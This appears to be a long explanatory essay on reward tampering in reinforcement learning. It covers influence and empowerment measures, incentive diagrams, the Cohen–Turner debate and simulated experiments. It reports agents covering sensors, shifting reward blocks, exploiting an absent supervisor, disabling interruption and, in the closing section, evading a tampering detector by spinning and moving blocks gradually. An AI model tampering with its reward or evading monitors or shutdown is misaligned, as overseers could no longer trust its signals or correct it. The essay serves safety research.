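### Longer horizons and rare actions

Causal action influence covers a single step, so it measures 0 bits of influence over the log while the panel is closed. If the agent instead chooses its action by coin toss at each of two steps, it opens the panel and then presses one time in four. An event with a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the two actions fully determine whether it happens, so the mutual information between the actions and the log is 0.81 bits. The log works as it did before, but the measurement now covers both steps needed to affect it.

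The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between the agent's actions and what happens on the last step. The panel starts closed in each case.

| | One step, coin toss | Two steps, coin toss for each | One step, pressing 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Score | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Log | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the agent presses only 1% of the time, as a trained policy might. The lamp responds to a press as reliably as ever, but the agent's measured influence over it falls to 0.08 bits because the lamp now flips so rarely that the action removes little uncertainty. Anyone who measured influence from the agent's ordinary behaviour could easily overlook the lamp, and would be even more likely to overlook the score.

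Seitzer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by calculating with uniformly random actions, whatever the agent's policy is. In the room, this would bring the lamp back to 1 bit if the network had seen enough presses to predict their effect. But uniform sampling works less well when there are many actions. If only one action in a thousand changed a log, a uniform choice would give the log about 0.01 bits. A sample of 64 actions, the number they used in the detection test, would include the one that changes the log only about 6% of the time, and otherwise the estimate would be 0. A language model that writes commands has far more than a thousand possible actions, so a low reading would be weak evidence that it can't affect its log.

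The numbers also don't show what anything in the room is for. The lamp has a higher value than the score only because it responds more reliably. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that a button able to cut the power to a million houses counts as just one bit, the same as the lamp in this example.

### Influence as an exploration bonus

Seitzer and colleagues also used the measure as part of an agent's reward:

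r(s) = r_task(s) + λ · C_j(s)

The number λ sets the size of the bonus. In one experiment with no task reward, the simulated arm learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. In another, the arm had to move the object to a target and got a task reward only for success. With a well-chosen bonus, it reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without one. A bonus that was too large dominated the task reward.

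They also used the measure to choose exploratory actions. The arm took the action whose predicted result differed most from the average prediction, instead of acting at random. This made learning about twice as efficient.

An influence bonus can also reward the early steps of a long sequence that random exploration would rarely complete. In the room, an agent given a bonus for influence over the log would receive it as soon as the panel was open, before the log had changed.

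*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same bonus to a four-legged robot that pushes boxes with its body. The robot earned a task reward only for getting the box to its target. It also received the bonus for influence over the box and a small penalty for abrupt changes of speed or direction. The researchers predicted the box's movement with a simple geometric rule, that the box moves when a nearby robot walks towards it, and trained a network to correct the rule's errors.

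When the path to the target was clear, several methods worked. When walls stood in the way, only the influence bonus and a novelty bonus for unfamiliar states of the box had notable success, and the influence bonus did better. The influence bonus failed in the tasks with walls when the researchers used only the rule or only the network, so the quality of the predictions mattered a great deal. A novelty bonus for the whole scene led to aimless movement in every task. The trained policies also worked on a real robot pushing a 5.5-kilogram box, with no further training.

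### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent could send through its actions into its own future observations. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recounts, Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. For an agent in state s that takes n actions and then makes an observation O, the formula is:

E_n(s) = max over p(a₁, …, a_n) of I(A₁, …, A_n ; O | s)

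The maximum is over every way of choosing the sequence of actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than on what it usually does. Empowerment over the lamp stays at 1 bit even if the agent rarely presses. Over two steps, the log's value rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, because the agent could choose the sequence "open, then press" exactly half the time. For a single step, empowerment is the highest causal action influence that any policy could produce over the whole state. Seitzer and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a lower bound on empowerment that is easier to compute.

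If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes that the agent can reach and tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stand still. The agent's five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, which corresponds to about 11 reachable squares, to 5.52 bits, or about 46. Calculating empowerment over longer horizons quickly takes much more computation, because the agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions and almost ten million of ten.

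An agent's empowerment depends on what it can observe as well as what it can do. In another of their examples, an agent in an open grid can push a box. If it observes only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If it also observes the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because there it can bring about more outcomes that it can tell apart.

The log has a similar effect in the room. If the agent observes only the lamp, its two-step empowerment is 1 bit. If it also observes the log, it can tell three outcomes apart. Pressing twice or opening twice leaves the lamp and the log as they were, pressing and then opening flips only the lamp, and opening and then pressing flips the lamp and changes the log. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

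### Would a reward for influence draw agents to oversight channels?

There seems to be no published experiment in which an agent was rewarded for influence and could also reach its own reward process, evaluator or log. The simulated arm would be enough for a first test. Researchers could add a switch that changes how the program computes the reward, then compare how often agents reach it with no bonus, with a bonus for influence over the object, and with a bonus for influence over everything in the scene. Until someone runs such a test, the answer has to come from the definitions and related results.

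Whether a measure of influence covers a score or a log depends largely on what the designers include. The simulated arm and the box-pushing robot earned their bonus only for influence over one object, so influence over a score or a file would have earned them nothing. With empowerment, the designer can similarly pick which parts of the state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls this selection a sensor. A designer can easily leave out the oversight channels by using a narrow sensor, such as the position of a box. If the sensor is broad, such as everything on a computer screen, the designer could include a score or a log without noticing, and influence over it would then count like influence over any other object.

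A bonus for influence over the log would also reward access rather than tampering. The agent would earn as much by standing at the open panel as by pressing the button. But tampering could easily follow, because some of the agent's exploratory presses would change the log, and if those changes raised the task reward, the agent could learn to repeat them.

The closest evidence comes from language models. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated the empowerment of agents that browse simulated websites. Their version measures how much the agent's actual behaviour affects later states, rather than the most it could affect them. In one test they removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. These steps earned no reward in themselves.

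GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value comes from the approximation. In another test, a Qwen model left the simulated Reddit site for outside pages, mostly the real Reddit, in about 40% of its attempts. This raised its estimated empowerment even though it was failing at its tasks.

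Song and colleagues did not train any model to increase this number. They suggest doing so in future work, but acknowledge that it could encourage unsafe exploration. A model trained this way could earn reward by gaining administrator access or by leaving the test environment. Song and colleagues also propose using the measure to monitor agents, by flagging moments when an agent gains control over much more of its environment. That seems a better use, since it would give the agent no direct incentive to raise the number.

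However, an agent may get its reward for influence from something harmless. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine with a display and an alarm. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off permanently. Playing keeps the display responding to the agent's buttons but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. The policies that maximise empowerment always play, because the display provides 1 bit of influence whenever it is the next thing observed, while inspection provides none. The proof covers only optimal policies, so it does not show what an agent would learn in practice.

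The lamp could play the same role as the display. Over one step, it already gives the agent 1 bit, the most that a choice between two actions can carry, so also observing the score adds nothing. Salge and colleagues also stress that empowerment is not designed for exploration. It ranks states once the agent knows how its surroundings work, and an agent with high empowerment has no incentive to learn more. The log would raise the agent's two-step empowerment only if the agent's model of the room already included it. A reward for empowerment would therefore be more likely to draw an agent to a channel it already knew about than to help it discover a new one.

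Salge and colleagues note that an agent that could sense all its past actions would have equally high empowerment everywhere, because each sequence of actions would leave a different record. A log of every action would have the same effect if the agent could read it, so a reward for empowerment would give the agent a reason to keep the log working.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers penalising empowerment to keep agents out of positions where they could easily do damage, but warns that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. It also notes that if someone nearby is writing down the agent's actions, this counts as maximum empowerment, however little the agent affects anything else. Avoiding that person could reduce the penalty, so the agent might learn to avoid being recorded.

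Some researchers reward agents for people's influence instead of the agents' own. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does this with language-model assistants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) studies a related objective, including in a small grid world, and argues that it might be safer than maximising an ordinary reward. But it also lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. An agent that manipulated its evaluator's beliefs would be manipulating an oversight channel.

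## What theory says about incentives and about what capable agents must know

Ordinary reward, without any bonus for influence, gives an agent a reason to tamper if some action raises the reward by changing the process that produces it. Theorists have worked out when an agent gains from such actions. They have also proved that some capable agents must have learned how their surroundings respond to their actions, which bears on whether an agent would find ways to tamper.

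### Drawing the incentives

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt and Hutter (2019, revised 2021) use these diagrams to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper.

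By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases its reward. Influence travels along the arrows, so changing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if the diagram contains a path of this form:

decision → … → X → … → reward

This test comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021). *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) covers the same ideas at greater length and reports that researchers have also applied the underlying concepts to fairness and manipulation.

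In the office, covering the lens can be an instrumental goal because a path runs from the robot's action through the camera image to the score. The movement log is unread and has no outgoing arrows, so the robot can't have an instrumental goal of corrupting it.

The test can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing its reward function, even though the path exists.

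Some variables affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. The agent's only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative. If the office robot used a thermometer only to decide when to open a window, it might wipe dust off the thermometer but would have no reason to hold a match to it.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter apply the test to a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

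In one version, the reward function is part of the grid. Two tiles hold the numbers that determine the reward:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

Stepping on a tile switches its number between −1 and +1. The user stands on another tile and sets θ_diamond to +1 and θ_rock to −1 when the agent visits. At the start, θ_diamond is −1 and θ_rock is +1, so the agent earns reward for rocks.

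Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things.

| What the agent does | θ_diamond, θ_rock | What it gathers | Reward it receives | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1, −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Steps on the diamond tile, avoids the user | +1, +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

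The agent can tamper with the feedback that would have corrected its reward function by walking around the user, or with the function itself by stepping on the diamond tile. In the diagram, both kinds of tampering follow the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, from an action through the next reward function to a reward. The designers hoped the agent would use only A₁ → S₂ → R₂, which goes through the state of the grid. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both numbers to +1 and gathers everything.

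Everitt and Hutter point out that it is the designers who interpret those two tiles as a reward function, since nothing in the rules of the grid marks them as one. They add that the condition that the agent should not avoid the user is also the designers' interpretation.

The last version concerns the agent's inputs. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each of the first four visits to a special tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four squares in the agent's view, where it stays as the agent moves. A fifth visit removes all the fake diamonds. The agent gets the most reward by visiting the tile four times and then walking to the goal area. This version's path is A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where Θᴼ is the relation between the scene and the observation O.

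If the agent and the reward function share a camera, fake diamonds placed in front of it also block the agent's view, and the agent may need to see what is behind them. With separate cameras, the agent can falsify the reward function's view and keep its own, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper. Engineers might install a separate camera to stop the agent from tampering with its score, but if the agent could still reach that camera, they would have removed a deterrent.

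### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. At time k, an agent normally looks for the plan that maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), which scores each future state S_t with the reward function Θ_t in place at time t. Schmidhuber's agent instead looks for the plan that maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), which scores every future state with the reward function in place when the agent makes the plan.

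In the grid, the current function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. A plan to step on the diamond tile and gather everything is now worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while gathering only the rocks is worth 2, so the agent has no reason to step on the tile.

Whether the agent will let the user correct it depends on how it predicts its own behaviour. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it predicts that it would gather the diamond after visiting the user. Its current reward function scores the diamond at −1, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as if its current reward function would govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. If the user then stands on its route, it accepts the correction and gathers the diamond.

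Everitt and Hutter cite analyses suggesting that common algorithms differ in how they treat possible changes to the reward function. Some versions of SARSA, which learns an action's value from what the agent actually does next, may naturally protect the reward function. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may naturally ignore changes to it.

These results assume, for example, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, an agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. An agent that otherwise protects its function might also alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

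The remedy doesn't prevent tampering with inputs either, because the current function gives a high score to a view full of fake diamonds. For that problem, Everitt and Hutter consider calculating the reward from the agent's estimate of the true state. If the agent has just taped pictures to its lens, its estimate takes that into account. This requires observations that sometimes reveal the true state and a reward function that can interpret the estimate correctly. The remedy also doesn't correct a badly chosen reward function, and it doesn't directly apply to the office robot as described earlier, because REINFORCE strengthens whatever action came before the reward that actually arrived.

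An agent could treat the user's corrections as evidence about a reward function that it doesn't know and can't change. It would have no reason to falsify the evidence, but it might interrogate the user to get more. If the designers wrongly described how corrections relate to the user's wishes, the agent might also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al., 2022) proposes training the agent only on effects of its actions that don't pass through certain delicate parts of the state, such as a person's opinions. Researchers have tried a related remedy, decoupled approval, in simulation. It separates the action that gets feedback from the action the agent takes.

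All of this analysis shows what an agent would gain by tampering if it knew the diagram, but not how it would learn the diagram. Everitt and Hutter say the diagrams show actual means to reward, and they deliberately make no detailed assumptions about what kind of agent could use those means. An agent can also follow a path without knowing the path exists, as the office robot did when it first covered its lens.

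### What competence requires an agent to know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must have learned to perform well. Their agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a number it tries to maximise. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing one variable at a certain value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent has to decide well without more training. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and its own.

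Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, its policy determines a complete causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model includes which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. The result holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions have finely tuned probabilities.

A made-up example shows how a policy can contain such information. An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on. The lamp is normally on with probability p, but an experimenter announces that she will turn it off with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The lamp is then on with probability (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes to "off" once this falls below one half. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.375 as q rises, p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter has found out how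 often the lamp is normally on just by watching the agent's guesses.

If the agent's regret could be as high as 0.05, p could be anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered model may lack some weak causal links.

The proof assumes that the experimenter knows the utility function and that the agent copes with changes to every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything else that the utility depends on. This last assumption holds for guessing about a lamp but not for covering a lens. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to actions that change the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan made this extension in 2025.

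Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to work out which environment they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, a nearly optimal agent must have different memories in each. For example, a robot that cleans two identical-looking offices, only one of which has a locked kitchen, would have to remember signs of which office it was in. But they assume that the same process produces reward in every environment, so the result doesn't cover a robot that has to remember which of two scoring programs is running.

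Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal directly with actions that change the environment. Their agent sees the state of the environment and receives a goal, such as reaching the kitchen and then the hall. A goal can contain up to n sub-goals in sequence, or offer a choice between sequences. The agent is competent if, for all these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An experimenter can then use its policy to estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most:

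√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To make the estimate, the experimenter gives the agent goals it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and observes which it chooses. For example, the agent might have to commit to a door opening at most k times in 100 pushes or to it opening more than k times. If the agent stops choosing "more than k" when k reaches about 80, it is acting as if the door opens on about 80% of pushes.

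With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.19 for goals with up to 11 sub-goals and 0.06 for goals with up to 101. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With up to 101 sub-goals and P = 0.001, the error could be 0.0047, almost five times the probability. A very competent agent might therefore have learned nothing about an event that happens once in a thousand tries, and a fault in a scoring program could be at least that rare.

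Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent sees the whole state. Like Lamb and colleagues' proof, it excludes irreversible changes. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem proves only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

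Myopic agents, which pursue only goals they can achieve with their very next action, don't need a model of their environment. They need to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an experimenter can't recover even rough transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal myopic agent. Such an agent might still have a model for some other reason, and it can also learn one-step tricks by reinforcement alone.

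### Does the model have to include the reward channel?

Neither theorem is specifically about oversight channels, so what follows is an inference. The environment in the 2025 theorem has states and actions but no reward. A scoring program can appear in that environment only as part of the state.

If all the robot's training goals concern rooms and floors, it can achieve them without knowing what happens when it pushes the wall panel that sets how strict the office scoring program is. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the robot to know this. The robot would have to model at least part of what the panel does if some goals required a particular panel setting, or if the panel also controlled lights the robot needs.

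An agent can also know how to change a channel without knowing that the channel affects its reward. A coding agent that can achieve many kinds of goals involving files must know how its edits change those files, including files of tests. But this competence doesn't guarantee that it knows the tests affect its reward. It would have to learn that from the rewards it received or from earlier training.

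The 2024 theorem could cover that arrow once it is extended to actions with effects. If the utility is the number that the scoring program produces, and the robot keeps this number near its maximum however the engineers change the camera or the program, then its policy must reflect how the camera and the program produce the number. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a robot that does well with just one camera and one program. In either case, it doesn't require the robot to model the unread log.

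Given these theorems, broadly capable agents likely know how to alter many of the objects around them, including some used for oversight. The theorems give much less reason to think that the agents know what those objects are for.

### Will trained agents aim at reward?

An agent might know how its reward is produced and still not act on that knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether training leads agents to pursue reward itself. Everitt and Hutter recount that Ring and Orseau described in 2011 how a highly capable agent might build a "delusion box" around itself and its reward function, and so completely control the inputs that determine its reward.

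Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can't separate the reward signal from what it represents. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number on the box or the number in the camera's image, and both hypotheses fit everything it has experienced. It can test them by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent learns that it can get the most reward by controlling what the camera films.

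The argument needs five assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. It must plan rationally, taking into account the value of information. It must not start out convinced that the reward is the number on the box. It must lose little by experimenting. It must also have a way to gain control that people can't stop.

The value of an experiment depends on the time left. Suppose the office robot earns 0.6 per evening by sweeping and thinks there is a 1% chance that covering the lens would earn 1. Trying it once would lose at most one evening's reward of 0.6. If 1,000 evenings remain, the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, so the experiment is worthwhile, but if only five remain, the expected gain is 0.02, which is too small to justify the possible loss.

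Cohen doesn't expect a chess program to behave this way. The hypothesis that it earns reward for winning is far simpler than one that includes a planet and a computer, and it is hard to see which pawn move would test between them. He also considers letting people press a button to mark a reward as false, but the agent could then conclude that the number in the image counts as reward whenever nobody has pressed the button. He is more comfortable with agents that care only about a short period, such as the next hour.

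Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training would not normally produce agents that pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, a person trains an AI to put away trash, and presses a button to update the AI's policy. This training strengthens the AI's decisions about trash. If the AI later understands what the button does, it can predict that pressing it would strengthen button-pressing instead, and that it would then put away less trash. An AI that cares about putting trash away therefore has a reason not to press the button.

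Turner argues that training for high reward favours agents that pursue anything that reliably accompanies reward as much as it favours agents that pursue reward itself. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also favours agents that seek red objects. Theorems show that some learning algorithms must find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner says the theorems' conditions fail in the real world because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

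His position is weaker if the agent presses the button by chance early in training. He accepts that the update would make another press more likely, and advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand the consequences. This precaution isn't possible for the office robot, because the camera is on its own mast.

In 2023, Turner added a note to the essay saying that it is about model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer, considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It also asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. Some agents are designed to aim at reward, because they search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised theoretical agent, does this, but doubts that AIXI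 resembles any real trained system.

Part of the dispute is about what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that shapes the agent as it learns. After training ends, the agent still chooses actions, but the measure no longer changes how it chooses them. In an agent that keeps learning, the measure continues to change how it chooses.

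Cohen and Turner disagree more substantially about what training demands. Cohen has in mind tasks where the agent must work out what earns reward as it goes along, such as a series of unfamiliar video games with 50 attempts at each. An agent that forms and tests hypotheses about reward should do well at these tasks. Turner's AI always gets its reward for the same job, so it can succeed without considering reward. Turner concedes that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, since that reasoning would help with all of them. He also says he hasn't analysed language models, which seems a serious gap because they may already reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

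The two positions predict different behaviour from an office robot that understands its camera but has never covered the lens. If Cohen is right, a capable robot with many evenings left should try covering the lens once, and keep doing so if its score rises. With only a few evenings left, it should not try. If Turner is right, the robot should keep sweeping even though it correctly predicts that covering the lens would raise its score.

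Engineers could also make the robot choose between a clean floor with no reward and a dirty floor with a reward. This test follows Turner's definition directly. To rule out habit, the engineers would need to offer a way of getting reward that the robot had never used but could predict would work. Researchers have begun to measure reward-seeking in frontier language models.

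## Simulated agents whose reward can be reached

Since 2017, researchers have built simulations in which ordinary learning agents can interfere with their own reward. Most of these agents start with no information about how their reward is produced, so they can learn this only by acting.

### A bucket and an absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid environments, each with two scores. The agent receives a reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures how well it does what the designers want.

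In the tomato-watering environment, the agent waters plants by walking onto their squares, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps on one particular square, a bucket goes over its head and makes every plant look watered. The hidden score counts only the plants that really are watered, so the bucket raises the reward without raising the hidden score.

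In the absent-supervisor environment, a short path to a goal crosses a yellow square and a longer path goes around it. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Crossing the yellow square subtracts 30 points from the visible reward only if the supervisor is present, but it always subtracts 30 points from the hidden score. The agent therefore has an incentive to take the short path when there is no supervisor. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short path then earns a visible reward of 47 but a hidden score of 17.

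Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C (a policy-gradient method) and Rainbow (a form of Q-learning), for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, and to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. In using the bucket, the agents had found an action that changes their own sensor. They had no such influence over the supervisor, and learned only that the same action has different consequences when the supervisor is absent.

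The bucket was easy to find because an agent only had to step onto the right square. Rainbow started with entirely random moves and reduced them to 1% over 900,000 steps. The researchers trained each agent with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so their results show what the agents do when training goes well and don't measure how often an agent finds the bucket.

In a third environment, one square has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button disables this interruption. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as theory had predicted. Rainbow was indifferent only because a small code change made it learn from the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had chosen, so whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped can depend on a detail of the update rule.

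These tests may seem unfair. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters every plant. Its reward doesn't distinguish the two. Kumar and colleagues likewise find it unclear how an agent trained to maximise one reward function should learn to maximise another. Their platform, REALab, lets designers choose what kind of feedback the agent learns from.

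### Reward stored as a distance

Kumar and colleagues describe the problem with a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action and also submits a query, K, which asks for feedback on something. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is just the action the agent took. The feedback then passes through two functions:

D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t)

D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})

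The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ, which could supply rewards, demonstrations or a judge's approval. δ produces the true feedback D from the current state S and the query. The corruption function c then turns D into D̃, the feedback that the agent observes. Corruption can depend on the next state, which the agent's action helps to determine, so the agent can influence its own feedback. If c always returned D unchanged, the agent would have an ordinary secure reward. The experimenters evaluate the agent with a separate true reward function.

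REALab is a three-dimensional simulation in which the agent controls a character that collects apples and sees the room from that character's viewpoint. A program stores each reward as the distance between two blocks in the room, and the agent reads that distance because the simulation has no separate reward channel. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object.

Suppose the first block, called the base block, stands at position 0 and the agent earns a reward of 1. The program places the second block, called the offset block, at position 1, so the agent reads a reward of 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 21, it reads 21, but the program moves the block back at the next step. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −20, the reward it reads is 20 too high for the rest of the episode, because the program still places the offset block relative to the base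 block's original position.

With the blocks, the feedback changes through the same simulated physics that moves everything else, whereas the bucket needs a special rule to make tampering possible. The researchers measure tampering by comparing the number the program wrote with the number the agent read. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order. An agent could bump into a block by accident, so its tampering rate means little without a baseline.

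### How agents found the blocks

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

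| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Given the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

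The agent that received the true reward directly had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a baseline for accidental tampering. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and the standard agent trained for three times as many hours. The results are averages over two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for most agents, but by 20% across three runs of the standard agent. That variation probably explains the difference between 78% and 84%, but it is too small to explain the difference between 78% and 6%.

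The standard agent had no built-in concept of a reward channel. It saw the blocks as objects in a room and received a reward that depended on them. It probably sometimes moved a block while exploring, which raised the reward by far more than any apple could. Training then made the actions that led to the increase more likely. By the end, as Kumar and colleagues describe, the agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them to new places.

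When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agent did not explore enough to learn that tampering was possible, so the researchers adjusted the distance. The 78% result therefore shows that a deep reinforcement learning agent can find its reward channel through ordinary experience, but not how likely this is in an environment that nobody has arranged for the purpose.

Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be more likely when the task involves the feedback mechanism. For example, an assistant that has to talk to its supervisor will try many things that affect the supervisor's opinions. The size of an action also matters, because a single exploratory action could be enough to tamper if it is an instruction that a lower-level controller carries out in hundreds of movements.

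Uesato and colleagues did not test whether the agent had learned a model of the blocks or only a habit. The test proposed earlier for the office robot would also work here. The researchers could store the reward in a different pair of blocks, stop the updates and see whether the agent still went to the old pair.

### Training on immediate approval

Four of the agents learned from approval instead of reward. Approval is a judge's score for a single action. It already takes the action's later consequences into account, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest immediate score. This is myopic optimisation, in which training gives an action no credit for feedback that arrives later.

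In the experiment, the judge was a neural network taken from the agent that had learned from true rewards. It scored each action by how much better the action was than the average alternative, with no penalty for tampering.

With Q-learning, tampering fell from 78% of episodes to 26%. The approval agents tampered only when they came across a block on their way to do something else, since walking towards a distant block brought no immediate gain. One collected apples until it reached a block, threw the block to get high feedback, and then went back to the task.

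However, the approval agents not only had a shorter horizon than the standard agent but were also guided towards the apples at every step by the judge's scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the short horizon alone. The result also depends on the layout of the room, because a myopic agent could tamper in every episode if its normal route always passed a block.

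### A detector that the agent learned to evade

A more obvious remedy is to detect and penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, using labelled examples from the standard agent and from the agent with true rewards. They then trained a new standard agent with a penalty proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering. They ended the episode if this probability exceeded 0.5, so that the agent could not make up for the penalty by tampering further.

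The detector worked well on behaviour like its training examples. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. When the researchers added the penalty to the agent that received true rewards, its rate of accidental tampering fell from 6% to 2%.

But the new agent still tampered in 84% of episodes. It learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, whereas the earlier agents had moved a single block to where they wanted it. In 46% of all episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector. Learning to tamper took longer with the detector than without it, so designers who checked early in training might have concluded that the penalty worked.

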